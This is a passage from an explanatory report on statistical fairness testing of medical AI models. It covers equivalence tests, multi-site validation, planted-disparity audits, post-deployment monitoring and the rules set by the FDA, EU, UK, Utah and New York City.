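1. Describe the use: which patients the model will see, what a positive result leads to and which error harms them. Choose the groups, the measure and the tolerance margin from that description.
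2. Preregister the threshold, exclusions, processing steps and statistical tests.
3. Check the reference standard and the recorded groups, for example by having clinicians re-examine a sample of cases from each group.
4. Test the model at several hospitals that had no part in its development, and report each hospital separately.
5. Compare these hospitals' data with data from the place where the model will be used, to find out which parts differ.
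6. Run an equivalence test on each gap.
7. Calculate how many wrong diagnoses, or how large a difference between hospitals, would reverse the verdict.
8. Repeat the test after the model goes into use, and decide beforehand what result would make the hospital stop using it.

Some of the groups should be defined by how hospitals collect the data. Bissoto and colleagues tested a model that detects enlarged hearts. Its sensitivity was 48% for men and 46% for women, but 59% for X-rays taken from back to front and 46% for those taken from front to back, which magnify the heart's outline. A hospital that takes more of its X-rays from front to back can therefore expect the model to miss more cases. If it uses that view more for one patient group than another, it can also expect a gap in sensitivity between them.

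Assessors should check the diagnosis labels before paying for data from more hospitals, because labeling software can make the same mistakes in every hospital's data. To compare the hospitals' data, they can use Schrouff and colleagues' reweighting test or Singh and colleagues' subgroup method.

### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap, whereas an equivalence test assumes the gap is at least as large as the tolerance margin. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for prices set by algorithms, so that a model passes only when the data give evidence that the gap is smaller than the margin.

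The standard version uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of five points, one test checks whether the data rule out a gap of five points or more against women, and the other does the same for men. The model has to pass both. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, this is equivalent to checking that the entire 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5 points. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end.

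Suppose an assessor tests three models.

| Model | Observed gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | −2 to 4 | Pass |
| B | 3 points | −4 to 10 | Inconclusive |
| C | 9 points | 6 to 12 | Fail |

Model B would pass under most other rules. Its observed gap is within the margin, and the gap is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the true gap could easily be 8 or 9 points. A model with an interval of 1 to 4 points would pass the equivalence test even though its gap is statistically significant, because every value in the interval is tolerable.

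The pneumonia model's pass also becomes inconclusive, with a 90% interval for the sensitivity gap of −5.4 to 9.4 points. With only 100 ill women and 200 ill men, and a sensitivity of about 85%, the interval is always about 15 points wide and can't fit inside a ten-point band, so even a model with no gap could not have passed.

The test needs about 870 ill patients in each group to give a model with no gap an 80% chance of passing. If the true gap is two points, which is still tolerable, it needs about 1,800 in each group.

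An assessor who requires a model to pass in every group doesn't need the Bonferroni correction, because a model with one excessive gap still has at most a 5% chance of passing that comparison, and therefore of being approved. However, the requirement makes fair models more likely to be rejected. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent comparisons will pass all ten only 11% of the time.

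The right starting assumption depends on the decision. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation from screening for problems. Certification declares a violation only when the data show that the gap exceeds the margin, which limits false accusations, while screening allows more false alarms near the margin to miss fewer real gaps. For model B, the certification rule would not declare a violation, because the interval includes tolerable gaps, but the model would not pass the equivalence test either. Certification suits a regulator deciding whether to penalize a company. A hospital deciding whether to use a model on patients should prefer the equivalence test, because the developer must then show that the gap is within the margin and has a reason to collect more data.

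The margin needs a medical justification. If a model misses 15% of ill men, a five-point margin allows it to miss 20% of ill women, a third more. Among 1,000 ill women a year, that is 50 more missed cases. If an error affects only 2% of patients in one group, the same margin allows a rate of 7% in the other, more than three times as high. For errors that rare, a limit on the ratio of the two rates makes more sense.

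### A company's test of its own product

Anterior sells software for prior authorization, the process by which US health insurers decide before a treatment whether to pay for it. The software uses language models to read patients' records and recommends either approving the request or sending it to a human reviewer, never refusing it. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared these recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. The study set a margin of five points in advance and used the same three verdicts, but with a 95% interval, which makes passing slightly harder.

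| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points |
| Ages 22 to 50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points |
| Low and high socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 points |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 points |

All four intervals lie within the margin. When the researchers adjusted for which insurance guideline applied and for other patient characteristics, the first three comparisons still passed, but every interval for race extended beyond five points. They correctly reported the result for race as inconclusive. A company that published only the simpler analysis could have claimed that all four comparisons passed.

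The margin is generous for error rates this low, since it would accept 6% errors in one group and nearly 11% in another. The main measure also gives equal weight to two different errors. Wrongly sending a request to a reviewer delays the patient's treatment, while wrongly approving one mostly costs the insurer money. The total error rates could match even if one group had more delays and another had more wrong approvals. Only 13% of the cases had a recorded race that the researchers could use, and they merged all non-white patients into one group. The evaluation treats the nurses' decisions as correct, and it comes from the company that sells the software.

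### Planting a known disparity

An assessor can check a fairness test by planting a disparity of known size and seeing whether the test detects it. For example, the assessor can pick a random group of patients, change some of the model's correct flags to misses so that its sensitivity for that group falls by ten percentage points, and run the whole analysis. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how often the test detects a gap of that size, and repeating it without the planted disparity shows how often the test gives a false alarm. For the pneumonia model, this would have shown before the real test that the sample was too small for any model to pass.

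Changing the model's outputs tests only the statistics. To test more of the process, researchers plant the cause of a disparity in the data and train a model on that data. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) did this with artificial medical images and compared each model with one trained on matching images without the planted bias. This comparison was needed because the groups differed slightly even without the planted bias. For example, if the gap is nine points with the planted bias and two points without it, the bias accounts for seven points.

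Bissoto and colleagues used their chest X-rays to test whether their search for hidden groups works. They added bright vertical lines, a hospital tag or both to some images, making each mark more common in training images that showed an enlarged heart. They then tested the model on images where each mark was equally common with and without the disease. The search received no information about the marks but separated all four combinations: neither, lines only, tag only and both. An assessor who knew about only one mark would have missed much larger gaps caused by the other. The marks were designed to have a strong effect, so the test shows that the search can find an obvious fault, but not whether it can find a subtle one.

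Roy and colleagues tested KAISEN, a complete audit procedure, in this way. They generated artificial records for 12,000 patients per disease across 16 diseases, using three random seeds for each disease, which gave 48 datasets. Income, education, insurance and neighborhood were related to one another, as they are in real populations. The models did not receive the 15 patient characteristics used to define groups, but they could still use indirect information about them in the clinical data.

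One part of KAISEN tries to identify the cause of a disparity. The researchers planted two causes. In one version of the data, they raised a misleading clinical value for the disadvantaged group without changing anyone's true risk, so the model was at fault. In another, they reversed about 40% of uninsured patients' diagnoses, compared with about 4% normally, so the labels were at fault. A third version had no planted fault. The diagnostic makes two measurements and compares each with the version without a fault:

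- how much the model's predictions change when suspect clinical values in the disadvantaged group are replaced with typical values from another group
- how much further the predictions are from the recorded diagnoses in that group than in others

The diagnostic attributes the fault to the model if the first measurement rises more, and to the labels if the second does. It was correct in all 144 cases (the 48 datasets in three versions each).

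The researchers then tested the diagnostic with its two main assumptions violated. When they introduced both faults at once, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 datasets and to the labels in 27, so every answer identified only one of the two causes. When the model was at fault but they gave the diagnostic the wrong list of suspect values, it missed the model's fault in all 48 datasets, reporting no material disparity in 36 and attributing the disparity to the labels in 12. It gave no warning in either case. Wrongly attributing the disparity to the labels could do more harm than reporting none, because it would lead a hospital to recheck diagnoses while the faulty model stayed in use.

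A hospital rarely knows which values to suspect or whether there is only one cause, so the perfect score on the original cases is little evidence of how the diagnostic would do in practice. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing and justifying the list of suspect values before the audit and publishing it with the result. For a comparison between groups, they recommend publishing the number of ill patients in the smallest group and the minimum detectable difference. In their results for age, for example, the gap between groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease, but they calculated that the data could reliably reveal only gaps of 33 points or more.

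Some of their calculations need correcting. They describe 12 of the 15 characteristics as underpowered, but seven of those 12 had significant gaps in all 16 diseases. The stated minimums must therefore be too high for the test they ran, probably because it pooled the three versions of each dataset and could also detect gaps in false positives. Their power table is also inconsistent, because for 1,000 patients per group it gives a 15% chance of detecting a five-point gap but lists 4.6 points as the smallest detectable gap. The 15% figure appears to count only ill patients, about one in seven, while the 4.6-point figure appears to count everyone. The 15% figure is the better guide for sensitivity, and it implies that an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap requires about 9,500 patients per group, more than the 8,000 they state.

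They also tested two ways of correcting a disparity between insurance groups. Separate thresholds for each group reduced the equalized-odds gap in all 48 datasets, by 28.5 points on average. Recalibrating each group's scores improved calibration in 33 datasets, but it reduced the equalized-odds gap in 19 and increased it in 28. After a correction, an assessor therefore needs to retest the measure that matters for patients, even if another measure has improved.

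### Hospitals that were not in the test

There are four main ways to deal with patients the test did not cover.

| Method | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test at more hospitals | The next hospital resembles those tested | Reliable diagnoses from many patients at each one |
| Reweight the test patients | Patients with the same records have the same risk at both hospitals | Detailed records from the new hospital, and a less precise result |
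| Calculate the worst case | The new hospital differs by no more than a chosen amount | Rejecting models that would have been fair |
| Validate locally, repeatedly | The hospital sees enough ill patients in each group | Work at every hospital, for as long as it uses the model |

Developers who test at more hospitals should choose ones that differ from each other. Five university hospitals with similar scanners and patients add less information than two university hospitals, a rural clinic and a screening program. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the people affected by a model assemble test sets themselves. For a skin disease model, a patients' group could collect photographs of eczema on dark skin and keep them secret so the developer couldn't tune the model to pass. Such tests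 can reveal failures that sampling hospitals at random would miss, but only if someone thinks of the right examples.

Reweighting uses patients with known diagnoses to estimate how a model will perform at a hospital that has records but no diagnoses yet. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this with a correction for selective testing. Suppose 20% of patients at the original hospital are over 70, compared with 50% at the new one. Doctors at the original hospital order the scan that confirms the disease for half of the patients over 70 and a quarter of the younger ones. Among scanned patients, the model is wrong for 20% of those over 70 and 10% of the others, or 13% overall. To represent the new hospital, each scanned patient gets this weight:

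weight = (share of such patients at the new hospital / share at the original one) × (1 / chance of a scan)

The weight is (0.5/0.2) × (1/0.5) = 5 for patients over 70 and (0.5/0.8) × (1/0.25) = 2.5 for younger patients. The estimated error rate at the new hospital is then 15%.

Ulichney and Coston's full method also predicts the model's error from patients' characteristics, which helps correct mistakes in the weights. On intensive care records from the eICU database, it was more accurate than methods that addressed only one of the two problems. The method estimates the overall error rate, so an assessor who wants to measure a fairness gap has to apply it to each group separately.

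The method assumes that patients with the same records have the same risk at both hospitals. It also assumes that, among patients with the same records, doctors were no more likely to scan those who had the disease. The data can't confirm either assumption. Every kind of patient at the new hospital must also have appeared at the original one and had some chance of a scan. An assessor can partly check this last requirement, and very large weights suggest it may not hold.

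In worst-case methods, the assessor sets a limit on how much the new hospital's population may differ from the one already assessed, then calculates the largest fairness gap that any population within that limit could produce. This doesn't require predicting how the new hospital will differ. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) introduced general bounds of this kind and suggested using them before deployment to identify uses where the possible gap is too large.

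Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, measure the difference between two populations by how far patients' data would have to move to turn one into the other. In the simplest version, no patient's data can move by more than a fixed amount. Suppose a model catches 85 of 100 ill women and 85 of 100 ill men. Suppose also that moving the data within this limit could put four of the women it catches below the model's threshold and three of the men it misses above it. In the worst case, the model would catch 81 women and 88 men, a gap of seven points, so it would fail a five-point margin despite having no observed gap.

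The guarantee from Ehyaei and colleagues applies only when the recorded diagnoses and groups are correct and the share of patients in each combination of group and diagnosis stays the same. Within each combination, such as ill women or healthy men, the patients' data can change in any way that stays within the limit. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) instead gives a bound on the model's error in similar populations where the outcome is equally common in every group. That requirement is a poor match for a disease that is more common in one group.

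The hardest part is choosing the limit on the size of the shift, because a small limit can exclude the hospital where the model will be used, and almost every model will fail under a large one. It's often more useful to ask how large a shift would reverse the verdict. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this idea to medical treatments. It defines a tipping point as the smallest shift at which the data no longer rule out that a treatment has no effect.

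The same approach works for the earlier model that detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. At the hospital where it passed, 80% of cases were severe in both sexes. If 80% of men's cases are also severe at another hospital, the gap in detection rates between men and women there is 35 × (0.80 − share of women's cases that are severe) points. The gap reaches five points when the share for women falls to about 66%. A hospital where only 40% of women's cases are severe could tell from its own records that the passing result doesn't apply there.

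### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital that repeats the test every month will see the gap move up and down by chance. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, helps to distinguish this from a lasting change by adding up deviations over time:

new total = max(0, old total + observed gap − expected gap − allowance)

The hospital gets an alarm when the total reaches a set level. Suppose the expected gap is four points, the allowance is one point and the alarm level is ten. If the gaps in five successive months are 6, 3, 8, 9 and 10 points, the totals are 1, 0, 3, 7 and 12, and the alarm comes in the fifth month. An alarm triggered only by a single monthly gap of 12 points would not have gone off.

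Roy and colleagues tested this method on their artificial data. They compared patients on Medicaid or without insurance to commercially insured patients, in successive batches of 1,200 patients. From the 20th batch onward, they made the model progressively worse at detecting disease in the first group. They tried setting the alarm level at different multiples of the gap's normal variation.

| Alarm level | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
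|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal variation | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 59 | 10 batches |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 27 | 21 batches |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 11 | 52 batches |

At the middle level, a hospital with 1,200 patients a month could expect a false alarm about every 21 months. A real deterioration would affect about 3,000 patients on average before the alarm, and one in six deteriorations would go undetected.

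The errors were spread very unevenly across the three random seeds used to generate the datasets. At the middle level, all 27 false alarms came from datasets generated with one seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from datasets generated with another. The method set each alarm level from the variation in the first eight batches. When the gap varied a lot in those batches, the alarm level was high and real changes were easier to miss. Three seeds are too few to say how common this is, but a hospital shouldn't copy another hospital's alarm level without checking it against its own data.

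Selective testing can also distort monitoring, because doctors may stop ordering scans for patients the model clears. The hospital should therefore keep following up a random sample of cleared patients in each group and track each group's error rates as well as the gap between them.

A change can be large and sudden. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID pandemic, when patients and their symptoms changed. The model was then temporarily switched off. The right response to a change that affects only one group is less clear. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists as unresolved whether and when a hospital should pause a model because its fairness has changed. A hospital could reasonably treat a CUSUM alarm as a reason to investigate, and pause the model for a group if a new test shows that the group's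 gap exceeds the margin. It should also repeat the test after every software update, because an update can widen or narrow a gap.

### Can any number of hospitals certify the next one?

This procedure can't assure buyers that a model will pass at their own hospital. However many hospitals it has passed at, the next one may have a different scanner, a different mix of patients, or doctors who record diagnoses differently. *From bedside to bench*, a review of clinical prediction research, similarly concludes that no tool can ever count as fully validated.

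Testing at several hospitals still puts an upper limit on the share of hospitals where a model is likely to fail. Suppose the tested hospitals are a random sample of those that might use the model, each verdict is correct, and the model passes at all of them. After five passes, the assessor can be 95% confident that the model would fail at no more than 45% of hospitals. After ten passes the limit is 26%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 passes. These figures are optimistic in practice, because hospitals that share data for research are not a random sample. A developer whose model has passed at five hospitals therefore has little basis for promising fairness everywhere, although the next hospital can use failures found elsewhere to decide what to check.

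The next hospital can reduce the remaining uncertainty by testing the model on its own patients. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for validation at each site before deployment, followed by regular checks. The hospital can first run the model silently, scoring real patients without showing doctors the results. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this as an intermediate step and argues that the amount of validation should match the planned use. A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients may not need to test it elsewhere, but a company that sells one widely does.

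Most hospitals can't collect 870 ill patients from each group in a reasonable time. With 100 per group, a hospital would usually detect a 14-point gap but could easily miss one of five or six points. It can test for large gaps itself and rely on combined results from other hospitals for smaller ones, as long as its patients resemble theirs. A hospital that sees only 20 ill patients a year from one group would need five years to collect 100, and until then its own results for that group will probably be inconclusive.

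## What regulators ask for before a model is deployed

A hospital with too few patients to run its own test has to rely on the developer's evidence, and the law strongly influences what that evidence contains. Most rules call for developers or users to consider differences between groups. Few call for information on how precisely those differences were measured, and none of the rules below sets a maximum acceptable gap.

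| Rule | Fairness evidence | Quality of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | Recommends results by sex, age, race and ethnicity | Recommends several sites, separate test data and an account of errors in the diagnoses |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI (2026) | Suggests tests across groups, but changes no policy | Asks the public how to set sample sizes |
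| US nondiscrimination rule, Section 1557 (2024) | Requires "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce the risk of discrimination | Nothing specific |
| US transparency rule for decision support (2024) | Requires some developers to disclose fairness results; a 2025 proposal would end this | Asks for results on outside data, if available |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Requires a search for bias in the data, but doesn't apply to medical devices yet | Requires representative data with few errors, but gives no sample size |
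| New York City hiring law (2021) | Requires a published ratio between groups | Requires the number of applicants, but no confidence interval |

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA had authorized more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices by July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Its most detailed advice on testing them is the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The guidance isn't binding, and its use of "should" means that something is recommended but not required.

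Much of the regulators' advice matches the validation steps in the previous section. Developers should write down their success criteria and a plan for comparing groups before the test. They should hide the test data from the people who built the model, and process those data as the finished product would. They should generally compare results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and brand of equipment. If clinicians supplied the diagnoses, the developer should report how many took part, what qualifications they had and how much they disagreed.

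The advice is weaker on sample size. Developers who claim that a device works well in a particular group should test it on enough members of that group to support the claim statistically, but those who make no such claim need only "reasonable numbers" of patients from each group. This gives developers a reason to avoid making claims about particular groups. Fifty ill patients per group could easily pass as reasonable, although a test that size would usually miss a sensitivity gap smaller than about 20 percentage points.

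The guidance also says that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate", preferably ones not used in development. By the earlier calculation, a model that passes at three randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to 63% of hospitals. Testing at three sites is much better than testing at one, but it falls far short of showing that a model will be fair at other hospitals.

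Under the guidance, developers can submit a device without any demographic comparison, but they should explain why it is missing, argue that the evidence is still adequate and describe how they have controlled the risk.

The FDA hasn't treated finishing this document as urgent. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on the B-list, for guidance the agency will publish "as resources permit" (FDA). In October 2026, Taylor reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, so a final version may follow.

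The FDA can also impose binding requirements, called special controls, on one type of device at a time. On November 30, 2026, it issued final orders for two types of software, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One type analyzes images from a swallowed camera, and its special controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives. Special controls could require a comparison between groups, but the FDA would have to write that requirement separately for each type of device.

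FDA scientists have also worked on ways to find bias before a model is trained. *Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tool for checking medical training data. The tool is probably G-AUDIT, which researchers from Johns Hopkins and the FDA described in *Detecting dataset bias in medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025). G-AUDIT rates each recorded attribute, such as the scanner that took an image, on how closely it is associated with the diagnosis and how easily a model could detect it in the data. An attribute that rates highly on both is a likely shortcut. Since the tool examines data, a hospital can't use it to find out whether a finished model uses the shortcut or how many patients that would harm.

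### What the public summaries contain

Hospitals usually can't see a developer's full application, but they can read the summary the FDA publishes when it authorizes a device. Several studies have counted how often these summaries compare patient groups.

- *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices. Summaries for 17 of them mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.
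- *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined 692. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the test, and 82% didn't give their ages.
- *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903, of which 505 had a reported clinical study. Of those 505, 29% gave data by sex and 23% addressed age groups.

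The three counts measure slightly different things, so they don't show a trend. They also don't show that developers skipped the comparisons, because the FDA may have seen results that the summaries left out. Either way, a hospital choosing a product can't find those comparisons in the summaries.

Even a summary with subgroup results may not be very informative. In the 2021 study, the median sample size was 300 among the devices that reported one. Suppose half of those 300 patients are ill and 10% of the ill patients belong to a minority group. Sensitivity for that group would then be estimated from only 15 people. If sensitivity is about 85%, a comparison with the other ill patients would usually miss any gap smaller than 27 percentage points.

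Medical Device Network reports that developers test many devices mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks. The FDA has noted that such tests aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions.

### Testing generative AI like a doctor

The draft guidance suits a model that gives one kind of answer to one kind of input, but a language model accepts almost any question and may answer the same question differently each time. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, asks how to test such products. It is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

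The main idea the FDA is considering is a competence test modeled on how doctors qualify. Doctors aren't tested on every case they might meet, so a model would likewise be tested on a sample of tasks, then checked in more realistic settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements of the first stage, including performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels. Another element covers repeated runs and rephrased questions, which would reveal the run-to-run disagreement described earlier. An FDA advisory committee had already recommended that developers report repeatability and error rates, though it noted that this may be hard for companies whose products use another company's model (FDA).

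The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms:

- running the product on real patients' past records
- running it in a hospital without showing anyone its answers
- having actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, in which researchers follow new patients

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), whether a product needs a prospective study would depend on the product and its risk. The FDA is also considering whether independent organizations could run some of the tests and keep the test data. That would make it harder for a developer to choose a favorable metric or test set after seeing the results.

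When a question has no single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. This could build existing bias into the test. If doctors give one group too little pain relief, a product that does the same would match the standard.

The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle how many patients from each group a test would need. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main difficulty and notes that the agency asks for advice on both. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the paper doesn't set out what level of evidence each level of risk would require, and that formal policy could be months or years away.

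The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer promises closer monitoring afterward. Of the proposals, this one has the largest consequences for fairness. Monitoring can reveal problems that no earlier test would have found, such as the effects of an update to the underlying model. But it can be slow to detect a problem, as the simulation by Roy and colleagues showed, and the delay can harm patients. Lenz observes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

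The paper drew more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report from a society for regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports assessing a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer would do. The Chamber warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. In earlier testimony to the FDA's advisory committee, the American College of Radiology said the agency should consider mandatory testing across diverse patient populations and monitoring in different healthcare settings. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

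The FDA also has not settled how to handle a product that works well at some hospitals and badly at others. According to the minutes of an FDA committee meeting, one participant asked whether poor results at one site should lead to a full recall. The speaker, Dr. Dreyer, suggested giving the organizations that use a product some responsibility for validating it.

### Software outside the FDA's reach

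Some clinical software never goes through FDA review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that software may fall outside the legal definition of a device if, among other conditions, it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, so the pneumonia model would still need authorization, though a program that estimates sepsis risk from a patient's chart might not.

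The FDA loosened its approach to such software in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had applied the exemption only to programs that offer a list of options. According to Danzis and Dworkin's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the most consequential change is the new treatment of programs that give a single recommendation. As the FDA leaves more software unregulated, two other federal rules, both from 2024, become more important.

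The first rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The rule prohibits discrimination through decision-support tools. From May 2025, it also required hospitals and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. It doesn't prescribe a test, a measure or a sample size.

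The focus on inputs is a weakness because a chest X-ray model can infer race from the image itself. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a model, but a hospital that checks only the list of inputs could overlook one.

The second rule, HTI-1, applies to companies that sell certified electronic health records. If such a company supplies a predictive model with its software, it must let users see facts about the model, including its performance and fairness in testing. It must also provide results on data from a different source, if they are available. The company chooses the fairness measure, so companies could report very different fairness results for two models with the same gaps.

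The government proposed removing these disclosure requirements in December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5 that aims to reduce the burden on software companies. The industry has complained about overlapping demands, and a letter from the trade association CTA describes uncertainty about where the FDA's authority ends and the health records regulator's begins. Removing the requirements could save companies work, but for software the FDA doesn't review, hospitals could lose the only fairness results they are entitled to see.

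Congress might change these boundaries. In October 2026, a senator released draft legislation that would give the FDA new authority over AI (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). Former FDA head Scott Gottlieb has proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

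The EU's AI Act goes further than US law by making data quality a legal duty. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which covers most diagnostic software. Article 10 requires developers to look for biases in their data that could harm people or lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and must reflect the place and setting where the system will be used. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

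Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions have to state that accuracy and how the developer measured it. Under Article 13, the instructions also have to describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The Act covers labels and differences between sites, at least in general terms. It doesn't specify how many patients make a dataset sufficiently representative or require a confidence interval for a gap in performance between groups. A developer could satisfy the wording with a dataset that has the right share of each group but only 20 ill patients from the smallest group.

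None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed that most of the high-risk duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices. It could instead add similar requirements through medical device law. Supporters argue that two overlapping sets of rules create duplicate work. However, device law requires, in general terms, evidence of safety and performance in the intended patients, and it has no equivalent of Article 10's explicit duty to search the data for bias.

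The UK still regulates medical software mainly under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate modern AI and set no specific fairness test. Its regulator, the MHRA, has tested ways of assessing AI products through its AI Airlock program, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules. US and UK officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

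### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is instead letting a company's AI treat real patients while doctors gradually check less of its work. The pilot began on October 5, 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Nolla Health's AI can issue a new acne prescription from a short list of topical treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

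Suppose 10% of the patients have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see. Then about 10 of the first 100 patients would have dark skin, and about 50 of the first 500.

| | First 100 patients | First 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected patients from the group | 10 | 50 |
| Highest error rate still plausible in the group if the physician finds no errors (95% confidence) | 26% | 6% |
| Chance of seeing no errors in the group if the true rate is 2% | 82% | 36% |

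Finding no errors among all 500 patients would rule out an error rate above about 0.6%. The pilot can therefore set an upper limit on the error rate that is ten times lower for patients in general than for this group.

Showing that the AI does worse for one group than for others is even harder. If the AI makes errors for 5% of the other 450 patients, its error rate in the group of 50 would have to be about 17% before a test would usually detect the difference. Weekly sampling adds little data, because if the physician checked 20 patients a week, only about two would belong to the group, and it would take another 25 weeks to see 50 more.

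These figures also depend on the physician recognizing every error. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may tend to agree with it, and one who has trouble judging acne on dark skin could make the same mistake as the AI.

The staged design is still reasonable for a low-risk treatment. A poor choice of acne cream is unpleasant but seldom dangerous, and 500 reviewed patients are enough to catch a fault that affects many people. The design would be much harder to defend for a model that rules out heart attacks. The state could improve it with little extra work by loosening oversight separately for each group. Doctors would then review every decision about patients with dark skin until they had seen perhaps 300 of them, by which time about 3,000 patients would have used the service. Finding no errors in those 300 would rule out an error rate above about 1% for that group.

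### A published ratio in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law names one measure. Employers there may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer has to publish an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = share of the group selected / share selected in the most-selected group

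If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.80. The law doesn't set an acceptable ratio, though federal hiring guidelines have long used 0.80 as a rule of thumb. A ratio based on so few people is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 1.09, so the tool may select women at a much lower rate than men or at a slightly higher one. The law doesn't require this interval to be reported, but readers can calculate it from the published numbers.

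In diagnosis, the ratio would mislead for the same reason as demographic parity. Pneumonia is twice as common among the men, so a perfect model's ratio would be 0.50. The pneumonia model's ratio is also 0.80, so a hospital that preferred the higher ratio would choose it over the perfect model.

A single required number is easy to calculate and to compare between companies, and a company can't switch to a more flattering measure. But the law leaves employers to decide whether it covers their tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them.

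### The price of stricter evidence

The strongest argument for stricter rules is that a single hospital can't easily produce the evidence itself. If the regulator doesn't ask for an adequate sample of a patient group before approval, the model is effectively tested on patients in that group after deployment. The public summaries show that voluntary reporting hasn't provided the missing evidence.

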